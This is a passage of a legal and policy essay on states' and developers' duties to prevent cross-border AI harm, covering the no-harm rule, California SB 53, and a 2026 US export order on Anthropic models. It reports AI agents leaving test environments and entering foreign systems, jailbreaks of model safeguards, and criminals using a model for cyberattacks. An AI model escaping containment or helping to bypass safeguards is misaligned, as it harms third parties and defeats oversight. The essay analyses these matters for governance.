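The articles also cover a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how they would apply to catastrophic AI risk. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by a private body of scholars, uses the same wording for the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere. Neither text specifies how low the probability may be. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail from the record of its parts, but nobody has such a record for an AI agent that might black out a foreign city. The Court's test is easier to apply without one, because it forbids a state to disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". AI-assisted hacking clearly meets that test. It is less clear that an AI-assisted pandemic does,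 because there is much less evidence for it.

#### Physical consequences

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission chose this phrase to exclude the effects of economic policy, such as unemployment abroad after a rise in interest rates. The phrase fits an AI agent that stops the pumps of a foreign waterworks, but it fits much less well if the agent copies a database and leaves every machine running.

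Coco and Dias reply that the no-harm rule is older and wider than these articles. They point out that it grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and that states have recognised losses such as anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of moving people. They also cite a treaty that protects telecommunications from electrical interference and a 1936 treaty against broadcasts that incite war. These treaties show that governments can agree to protect each other from non-physical harm. They are weaker evidence that governments already had a general duty to do so, because such a duty would have left less need for special treaties. Coco and Dias also quote the Commission's first drafter, who said that nobody had meant to confine the subject to ecology. But he was discussing "physical uses of territory" in the same sentence, so the quotation gives little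 support for applying the rule to stolen data.

An example in the International Law Commission's commentary makes it harder to apply the articles to open weights. The Commission explains that the use of weapons in war is not a consequence of stockpiling them, although the stored explosives do carry a risk of accident. By this reasoning, the articles could cover an agent that escapes from a test, because the escape is like an accidental explosion. A criminal's misuse of published weights is more like an army's use of the stockpile, which the articles would leave to other rules. A supporter of applying the articles to open weights can answer that the Commission was thinking of a guarded store, whereas publishing weights lets anyone obtain them. This distinction seems fair, but no court has drawn it.

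#### Origin, measures and warnings

The origin of the training run's risk is easy to identify because the data centre is in the United States. If the American company trained its model in a Gulf state instead, that state would be the state of origin, but its officials might know little about the model. Pemmaraju describes the same difficulty after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when gas leaked from a chemical plant that an American company controlled. Developing countries objected that they might have to answer for risks that only a foreign multinational understood. An earlier draft of the articles would have held a state accountable only if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. Under the 2025 opinion, limited expertise lowers the standard of care but does not remove the duty. The company's home state might also owe a duty of care, because the articles cover activities under a state's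 jurisdiction or control as well as those on its territory.

A release of model weights also begins in an identifiable place, but the developer's state has no control over the copies afterward. If someone in a third country uses a copy to attack a hospital, the attack originates in that country, whose government has its own duty if it knows about the attack. The developer's state can be at fault only for what it allowed before the release.

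In its climate opinion, the Court said that appropriate measures include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and it expected states to use readily available technology. For the training run, that could mean requiring the developer to isolate its test systems and monitor the agents. Few people would call this impossible, even if Weil is right that accidents will happen anyway. For open weights, a state could require tests and make release depend on the results. A government could argue that its restraint is pointless if a competitor abroad publishes an equally capable model a month later. The Court did not accept this type of argument for greenhouse gases, because each state has to do its own part. The argument is stronger for weights, because a competitor's release can completely replace the one a state prevented, while a tonne of carbon that one country does not emit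 stays out of the air.

Under the 2001 articles, a state must authorise any activity within their scope before it begins, and must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. For AI, this means a state could not leave the decision to train or publish a model entirely to the company. The duty to assess has the strongest support in case law, though each state decides what an assessment must contain. The duty continues after the activity begins, since the Court held in Pulp Mills that operators must monitor a project's effects throughout its life if necessary. Continued monitoring suits training runs, because a model can acquire abilities during training that nobody predicted. Once weights are published, monitoring comes too late to change anything, so the assessment before release would have to consider what the model can do after users remove its safeguards.

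If the assessment shows a risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. This goes far beyond the duty in the nuclear treaties to report an accident. The procedure works for two countries that share a river, but with an open-weight model, nearly every UN member is likely to be affected, and six months is about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones in cyber skills. Other countries had four days' warning of Kimi K3, and the warning did not come from China.

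The articles let a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or that protects industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith. Much of what a foreign government would want to know about a leading model fits one of these exceptions. Affected states also have no veto, as Pulp Mills confirmed. If they think a state has failed to warn them, they can ask for consultations and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity during those talks. If the disagreement continues, either side can call for an impartial commission to establish the facts. This procedure would be useful for AI, where governments often cannot agree on what a model can do, but states have not made it binding.

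### The claim that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. They concede that nobody can say how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but note that experts generally agree the risk is above zero. They regard the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible harm, as a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must act against the risk of extinction before anyone has proved it.

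Druzin and colleagues' argument relies heavily on the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns the environment and refers to "cost-effective measures". Governments have long disagreed over whether it is a binding principle or only an approach. In Pulp Mills, the Court said that precaution might help to interpret a treaty but did not shift the burden of proof. In 2025 it went further and made precaution a guide to the diligence that a state owes. This supports their argument but does not establish a free-standing obligation. Precaution means that a state should not wait for certainty when it already has a duty to prevent harm, and someone still has to show that this duty covers AI.

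Precaution also leaves open what a state must do. Banning the training of larger models, requiring a licence and requiring a laboratory test would all respond to the risk of extinction, but their costs differ enormously. A government that knows only that the probability is above zero cannot determine which of them is cost-effective. For AI-assisted hacking, a state can rely on past incidents instead of a principle for unproven dangers. After the intrusions of 2026, the American government could not plausibly claim to be unaware that test agents might enter foreign systems.

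#### The right to life abroad

The right to life is well established and covers threats from private companies, but it is less clear whose lives a state must protect. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, obliges a state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2018 that states must also control activities at home, including those of companies, that have a direct and foreseeable effect on life abroad. The Committee's interpretations are influential but not legally binding. The United States has long maintained that the treaty does not apply outside its territory, and China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

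Regional courts have disagreed about whether a state's jurisdiction covers people abroad who are harmed by pollution from a source it controls. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that it does. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in this way for young people in Portugal who had complained about the emissions of 32 other countries. Neither court has authority over the United States or China.

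This limit matters much less for human extinction, the danger that Druzin and colleagues have in mind, than for a smaller disaster. A state that must protect its own residents from extinction has to protect everyone, because it cannot save its residents separately. But if criminals use an American model to shut down hospitals in Kenya, the patients are outside American territory, and on the American view of the treaty, their right to life places no duty on the United States.

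#### Due diligence in cyberspace

Coco and Dias argue that, whether or not AI could cause extinction, states must already exercise due diligence over its design, development and use, under both the no-harm rule and the principle from the Corfu Channel case. The Corfu Channel principle is better suited to stolen data because it covers any act contrary to another state's rights, physical or not. However, it applies only if the state knew or should have known of the harm. Coco and Dias answer that everybody knows machine-learning systems fail in situations they weren't trained for, so a state should have known of harm from using them in such situations.

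Treating awareness that AI systems sometimes fail as knowledge sets the bar very low, since nearly every technology sometimes fails. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania knew that mines were in a particular strait. A government would more plausibly have knowledge this specific if it had read a developer's report of agents leaving their test environment and then let the developer run the same test again.

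States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), an article from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the dispute through the work of a group of government experts. In 2015 the group agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts by computer, but it called this a voluntary norm. In 2021 it added that a state counts as knowing about an act if it is aware of it or another state has notified it in good faith. The group did not ask states to monitor all computer activity on their territory.

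Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support such a general obligation. Customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, so an objection from the country with most of the leading developers somewhat weakens the case for the obligation. Supporters can respond that the Corfu Channel principle applies regardless of the technology used, so they don't need to prove separately that it covers computers. I have found no court decision that settles the matter.

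The dispute exposes a weakness in the case for an existing duty. The Corfu Channel principle is broad enough to cover AI harms, but it requires knowledge of the danger. The no-harm rule applies as soon as there is a risk, but its cases concern physical and mostly environmental damage. A duty to prevent non-physical AI harm before anyone knows of a particular danger would need the breadth of the Corfu Channel principle and the earlier starting point of the no-harm rule. Coco and Dias may be right that the law is moving towards such a duty, but the older cases do not establish one.

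#### Harm through third parties

Much AI harm depends on a decision by someone other than the developer, as when the group GTG-1002 chose its targets and used Claude to attack them. The state where the model is located may still be in breach. Albania was responsible even though someone else may have laid the mines, and in 1980 the Court held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran from militants. But in both cases the danger was on the state's own territory, and the state could have acted while it lasted. The United States was in a similar position while GTG-1002 was using an American company's servers. The developer's home state is not in that position when someone runs a downloaded model on a computer in another country.

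The harm also has to be foreseeable. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity who writes about states' own use of AI in cyber operations, argues that a state cannot call an attack unforeseeable if it exploited a known weakness in the state's system. The same reasoning could apply to open weights, because everyone in the field knows that users can strip out a model's refusals. But even if the harm was foreseeable, the release did not cause the loss in the ordinary sense if the attacker would have succeeded just as well with another free model. Under Brunnée's reading of the climate opinion, an affected state could still complain about the lack of precautions, though it could not recover the loss.

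### The new work on due diligence and the limits of the duty

The International Law Commission may settle some of this. In 2025 it took up "due diligence in international law" as a separate topic and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. According to UNIDIR, Ridings acknowledges in her first report, from April 2026, that the legal character of due diligence is unclear. She proposes to identify elements that apply both generally and in special fields, potentially including computer technology. A clear statement that due diligence binds states in cyberspace would help the countries that AI agents have entered, but it may not come soon. The Commission took 23 years to produce its articles on prevention.

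If every disputed point were eventually resolved in favour of the supporters of binding duties, the United States and China would owe other states a duty to regulate their developers with proper care, which would include assessing serious risks and warning those exposed. Australia or India could accuse them of a breach without waiting for a disaster. Getting a ruling would be harder, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force.

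The no-harm rule would put no duty on the developer itself until its home state, or an affected state with jurisdiction over it, passed a law imposing one. The Trail Smelter tribunal limited how much sulphur the smelter could emit, but Canada was the party to the case and had to make the company comply.

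## What developers could be required to do, and what their home states now require

A government that wants to prevent AI harm abroad could put duties on the developer, the companies that rent out chips, the businesses that build products on a model, or the people who use it. Most proposals begin with the developer because it has the most control over the model, knows the most about it and profits from it.

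### Why the duty should fall on developers

The developer decides what a model learns, how well to guard the weights and whether to publish them. When Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it took a precaution that hospitals and foreign governments could not have taken themselves. But a developer's control is incomplete, because a model's abilities now depend heavily on what people do with it after training, such as letting it make many attempts, giving it longer to reason, or connecting it to tools and a memory (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power might match a larger one if it gets enough attempts. A business that builds an agent on a modest model may therefore create a danger that the model alone did not pose. That is a good reason to regulate the business in addition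 to the developer, rather than instead of it.

The developer also monitors training, runs the tests and, when it offers the model through an API, usually has the usage records. But its knowledge is incomplete. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, after Anthropic and its partners had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. A duty to know a model's risks should therefore include letting outsiders look for them.

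The argument from benefit is that the developer earns money from a model while people abroad bear part of the risk, so the developer should spend some of those earnings on precautions. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because users abroad benefit too, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn very little from the riskiest kind of release. Benefit is a fair basis for dividing the cost of precautions, but control and knowledge are better grounds for deciding who must take them.

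A critic will object that someone other than the developer does the harm, and that locksmiths are not imprisoned for other people's burglaries. GTG-1002 chose its own victims, as does a criminal who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital.

Legislatures routinely put duties on people who supply dangerous things. Under a 2019 European Union regulation, businesses that sell chemicals used in home-made explosives must report suspicious purchases and significant thefts from their stock within 24 hours. A shopkeeper who ignores a suspicious attempt to buy forty litres of concentrated hydrogen peroxide is liable for failing to report it, not for any bombing that follows. The duty is reasonable because the danger is foreseeable, the product adds a lot to what a criminal could otherwise do, and the precaution is easy to take. Kitchen knives don't meet the second condition, since anyone can find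 another sharp object. Similarly, an AI model that only polishes the grammar of fraudulent emails adds little to what a criminal can already do, whereas one that can carry out most of a network attack unaided adds much more.

The objection has more force when a foreign government does the harm. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, checking and restricting models in use, and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and gave the same rating for five. A developer cannot reasonably be required to guarantee that a determined intelligence service will never misuse its model, but it can be required to make reasonable efforts, such as those that let Anthropic cut off the state-sponsored group GTG-1002.

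A bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The no-harm rule sets the same standard for states.

### What the UN and the OECD expect

Companies already have responsibilities to people abroad under international standards. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm, and all three occur with AI. A company causes harm when its own test agent reads patients' records in another country. It may contribute to harm when it sells access to a customer despite clear signs that the customer is a criminal. Harm may also be directly linked to its product without the company contributing to it, as when a customer's customer misuses a model the company supplied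 with care.

In the first two cases the company should stop the harm and help to remedy it. In the third it should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce the harm. To find such problems early, it should assess its effects on people, act on what it learns, check whether the action worked, and report on it. If it can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable. A developer would therefore address risks of mass death before embarrassing chatbot answers, even if the embarrassing answers are far more common.

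The commentary adds that this responsibility applies wherever a company operates, whether or not governments meet their own obligations. A gap in home-state law therefore doesn't excuse a developer. But the principles create no new obligations in international law, and no court can enforce them as they stand.

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from about fifty governments to companies operating in or from their countries. The United States has adopted them, but China has not. A 2023 revision made explicit that companies should look for harm connected with the development, sale, licensing and use of technology.

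Unlike the UN principles, the Guidelines have a complaints procedure. Each participating government must set up a National Contact Point, an office that examines complaints, offers to mediate and publishes a statement on the outcome. If an American developer's AI agent read an Australian's records, the Australian could complain to the American office. But the developer could decline to take part, and the office could not fine it or award compensation. Such standards are useful mostly as a basis for later legislation. France and Germany, for example, wrote similar requirements into binding law for large companies.

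### Which duty suits which channel

A safety duty is useful only if it applies while someone can still stop the harm. That window differs for published weights, stolen weights, APIs and agents, so a single rule for all four would be either too weak or needlessly expensive.

| Channel | Duty | What it could prevent | Main limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Test the model with its safeguards removed, then decide on release | Release of a model with dangerous abilities | Tests miss some abilities; a rival may publish anyway | Delay, and lost benefits if the developer withholds the model |
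| Stolen weights | Guard the weights and limit who can copy them | Leaks and ordinary theft | The most capable state hackers | Slower research and expensive security |
| API | Check customers and monitor for misuse | Repeated or large-scale misuse | False identities; attacks that look like honest work | Refused requests and less privacy |
| Agents | Isolate tests, limit permissions and keep logs | Accidental intrusions and unexplained ones | People who direct an agent to attack | Slower and less realistic tests |
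| All four | Tell foreign victims promptly | Further damage | Cannot undo the first damage | Staff time and embarrassment |

#### Testing and securing a model

Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted the tests to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. All of these could harm people abroad, so the tests would protect them even if the law never mentioned foreigners.

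Passing such tests cannot require safeguards that nobody will ever get around, because a duty to prevent every jailbreak would amount to a ban. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, from a narrow one, which unlocks a specific behaviour. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but the company thinks people will eventually find some in the industry's models. This view suits a company that has just had a model recalled, but it is probably right.

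A more workable rule would scale the response to the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The company is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A regulator could borrow the scale but should set the score at which a developer must act, because developers bear the burden of acting too early, while the harm from a late response falls on other people.

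The case for guarding weights is easier to make, because even a developer indifferent to harm abroad wants to protect its product from theft. It may still spend too little on security, because it would not bear all the harm a theft could cause. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights, from bribing staff to compromising hardware. According to the report, stopping the most capable states would take years of work and help from governments. A law could reasonably require protection against criminals and insiders now, and more as the technology improves.

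#### Monitoring an API

A developer can monitor its API with a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Because attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, even an accurate classifier can block far more honest requests than attacks. In an invented example, 100 of 10 million requests are serious attacks. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of other requests would stop 99 attacks and refuse about 100,000 honest requests, or roughly a thousand for every attack stopped.

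Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It also accepts that the filter it added in June interrupts ordinary programming more often. These measures hinder, among others, software engineers in other countries who are trying to repair their own systems.

The company also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it says hurts it with customers. This policy can help or burden people outside the United States. A hospital in Peru is safer if Anthropic can recognise an attack on it, but a Peruvian law firm using the model has to let an American company keep its requests for a month.

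Customer checks are less intrusive because they cover customers' identities rather than the content of their requests. Proposals that Ansari reviews would require companies renting out computing power to verify customers who train advanced models, much as banks verify account holders. This works for a few large customers on long contracts, but it is harder for an API that receives many small requests, often from other programs. An attacker can also spread the work across many accounts. A sensible rule might require light checks for ordinary access and strict ones for access to the most dangerous abilities.

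Fifteen of Ansari's twenty mechanisms build on commercial technology that at least one major provider already uses, although some would need more work before a regulator could rely on them. A developer would have difficulty arguing that complying with a requirement to use those fifteen is technically impossible.

#### Containing agents and warning victims

An agent can do harm before its developer releases anything, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A duty that begins only at public release would miss such accidents, and Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators concentrate on release although the July failure was one of containment. The duty should therefore begin with testing. Before giving an agent internet access, the developer could isolate the test from outside systems, remove any passwords the agent does not need, and arrange for a person or program to stop it if it leaves the permitted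 area. These steps slow testing, and an isolated agent may behave differently from one with real tools. A developer can reduce the second problem by building imitation websites and networks inside the test.

Logs let the developer discover an intrusion and tell the victim what the agent took, though they do not stop it. Developers could also make their agents identify themselves to the computers they contact. A victim like Hugging Face, which could not tell whose model had entered its servers, would then know whom to call. Criminals would remove this identification, so it would help mainly with accidents.

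Notifying foreign victims takes a developer little effort because it already knows what happened by the time the duty applies. The Indian organisations learned about their intruders only because the developers chose to report them. A binding rule could give a developer 72 hours after it confirms an intrusion to tell the victim or the national cybersecurity agency, with a short extension when a warning would help an attacker who is still active. The victim could then change stolen passwords before somebody else used them, though it would not recover the data.

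#### Why the work on open weights comes first

A developer that offers a model only through an API can still fix dangerous flaws it missed before release. Suppose testers find and repair 80 per cent of a model's dangerous flaws before release, and later monitoring leads to repairs for 90 per cent of the rest. Only 2 per cent of the flaws then remain. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with a copy can refuse the later repairs, as criminals will, and that copy keeps 20 per cent of the flaws. To leave only 2 per cent in such copies, testers would have to find and repair 98 per cent before publication.

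The testers must also examine the model as a criminal would use it, with its refusals removed and its abilities improved by further training. If the results are bad, the developer can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, publish a smaller model, offer the large one only through an API, or delay release until defenders have prepared.

Each of these options burdens people who rely on open weights, and that burden can outweigh a small reduction in risk. A duty to test and wait should apply only to models that would substantially increase the danger, not to the great majority of open models.

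### Whether home states count harm abroad

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law (Council on Foreign Relations, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme under which developers could give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days (Compliance Week, 2026). The binding rules on catastrophic risk come from individual states. California's matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there.

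#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out four main duties. All covered developers must post a report before releasing a new model and must report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office.

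SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition does not limit the victims to Californians or Americans, so on its ordinary meaning, deaths in Kenya count the same as deaths in Oakland.

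SB 53 regulates what a developer does in California, where it writes its framework and assesses its risks, even though the possible victims are elsewhere. American judges' usual presumption that a state's laws stop at its borders should therefore not matter much here. The law also protects foreigners, although the legislature may never have thought about them.

The protection is weak in other ways. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework and be honest about it, but does not set an acceptable level of risk or let the state block a release. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

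The threshold excludes nearly every cross-border harm observed so far. An agent that reads confidential records in Noida causes no death or property damage, so SB 53 does not require the developer to report that act alone. Even after a catastrophe, the developer reports to a Californian office within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, it must tell an appropriate authority with jurisdiction within 24 hours. A generous reading might include the Kenyan police, but the law does not clearly require the developer to notify them.

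New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, so deaths abroad should count in the assessment in all three states. New York's original version covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but it did not limit where the victims could be.

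Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state AI law to make developers hire independent auditors to assess their compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), though that duty starts later than most of the act. An auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test, which a foreign government would struggle to find out on its own. But the auditor checks the developer's conduct against the act and the developer's own framework. If that framework doesn't cover hospitals abroad, the developer may comply fully and still leave them exposed.

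The Illinois act requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $3 million in a little over two days. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so neither Illinois residents nor foreigners can sue under it, and a foreign government would have to persuade the attorney general to bring a case.

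Federal rules could replace some of these duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and that developers can satisfy the corresponding state requirements by complying with them. The effect on people abroad would depend on whether the federal rules kept a definition of harm with no national limit.

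#### The White House accord and China's rules

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A company that ignored it might anger the president, but the accord gives people harmed by the company no new right against it, whether they live in the United States or abroad. The accord could still help people abroad if the auditors find problems and the companies fix them for all users.

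China's main rules on releasing AI services, issued in 2023, cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop such technology without offering it to the public there. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The accompanying standards focus on unlawful content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, and the rights of individuals.

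The rules therefore apply to a Chinese developer that publishes its weights abroad if it also offers a chatbot at home. They may not apply to a developer that serves only foreigners. Neither developer has a clear duty under these rules to check whether criminals could use the weights to attack a hospital in Jakarta. Foreigners may benefit indirectly, since a model that has passed a Chinese assessment may have lost some dangerous abilities in the process.

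China has also begun to address dangers beyond content. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the use of AI to acquire weapons knowledge. The framework is guidance, so a developer could disregard it without breaking the law.

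| Rules | Legal force in December 2026 | Does harm abroad count? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Yes, on its wording, above 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly from 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| White House accord | None; voluntary | Creates no enforceable duty to anyone |
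| China, 2023 rules | Binding | Not expressly; they cover services to the public in mainland China |

### The American export directive of June 2026

The American government used much stronger powers in June 2026 than any of these laws contain. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department and withdrew both versions within hours.

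The letter required a licence for every foreign user, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Americans also lost access because the company could not check users' nationality.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In the company's later tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 reproduced the one working demonstration of an attack.

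Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about a hundred American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the letter. Foreign partners in the Mythos programme waited longer.

#### What was new in law

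The department had sent such letters before, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters let the department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without publishing a rule and inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because the earlier ones concerned particular buyers.

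Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

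Both grounds required the department to go beyond its earlier practice. It had to treat the model itself as controlled technology, although an earlier rule, since abandoned, had covered only weights. It also had to treat use of the model through an API as an export, although the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had issued opinions that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

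Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible on its face, because the export rules cover information necessary for using controlled items, and a model's answers might contain it. The theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

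#### What defenders lost

Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the US government to lift the order. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it.

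The signatories also said Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws. If so, defenders could switch to another model, and they lost less than the letter suggests. The loss is clearer for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so by its account, foreign defenders who relied on it had no equal substitute. Switching also takes time. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, without notice or any contractual remedy.

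The order may also have pushed users towards open-weight models, which have the fewest controls. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* reports that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and lists Chinese open-weight models among the alternatives. Another American order could not cut off a customer who has moved from an API to downloaded weights, but no developer could monitor that customer for misuse or ban an attacker. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the view that Washington meant to use a "kill switch" against Europe and thinks officials may have had a legitimate security concern. That is plausible, but losing a tool harms a hospital whatever the officials intended.

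#### Control over access and a duty of care

The June order and a duty of care protect different people. The order restricted foreigners' use of a model, while a duty of care would restrict what the developer could do to foreigners or allow others to do to them. One government can impose both on the same company, and both can lead to the same repair.

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 against a hospital in Perth without a licence, while the hospital's Australian security staff could not have used it to look for the weakness first. A duty of care would have required comparing how much the bypass increased the danger to each of them with how much losing the model would harm them. The export rules required no such comparison. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that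 the letter's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence services might exploit the models.

Access controls can still protect people abroad. The members of GTG-1002 were foreigners, and keeping them away from Claude would have spared their victims in several countries. Refusing a licence to a criminal in one foreign country may also protect a bank in another. But this protection is incidental, and access controls don't stop an agent that leaves a test in California and enters an Australian database on its own.

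The order shows that an American official can make a leading developer withdraw a model worldwide in an afternoon. The United States therefore has the power that a duty of care towards foreigners would need, at least until the model's weights are public. It lacks a law directing officials to use that power for the people abroad whom the model might harm. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, lawmakers and regulators were still considering export controls and licences for foreign access after the models became available again. A licensing law could also protect people abroad if it made officials count expected harm there, including the harm to defenders who lose access, and let foreign governments submit evidence before a decision.

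## How an affected country can bind a foreign developer

Countries at risk from foreign AI models can pass their own laws to protect themselves, without waiting for the United States or China to do so. International law gives them considerable freedom to pass such laws, but almost none to collect a fine or inspect a laboratory in another country's territory.

### The *Lotus* and the grounds for legislating abroad

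On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, killing eight Turkish people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France objected that Turkey could not try a Frenchman for what he had done aboard a French ship outside Turkish waters.

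The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote, after the judges split six to six. The Court found no rule that stopped Turkey from applying its law, since the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory. But it also held that, unless a rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could try Demons because he had come to Constantinople, but it could not have sent police to arrest him in Marseille.

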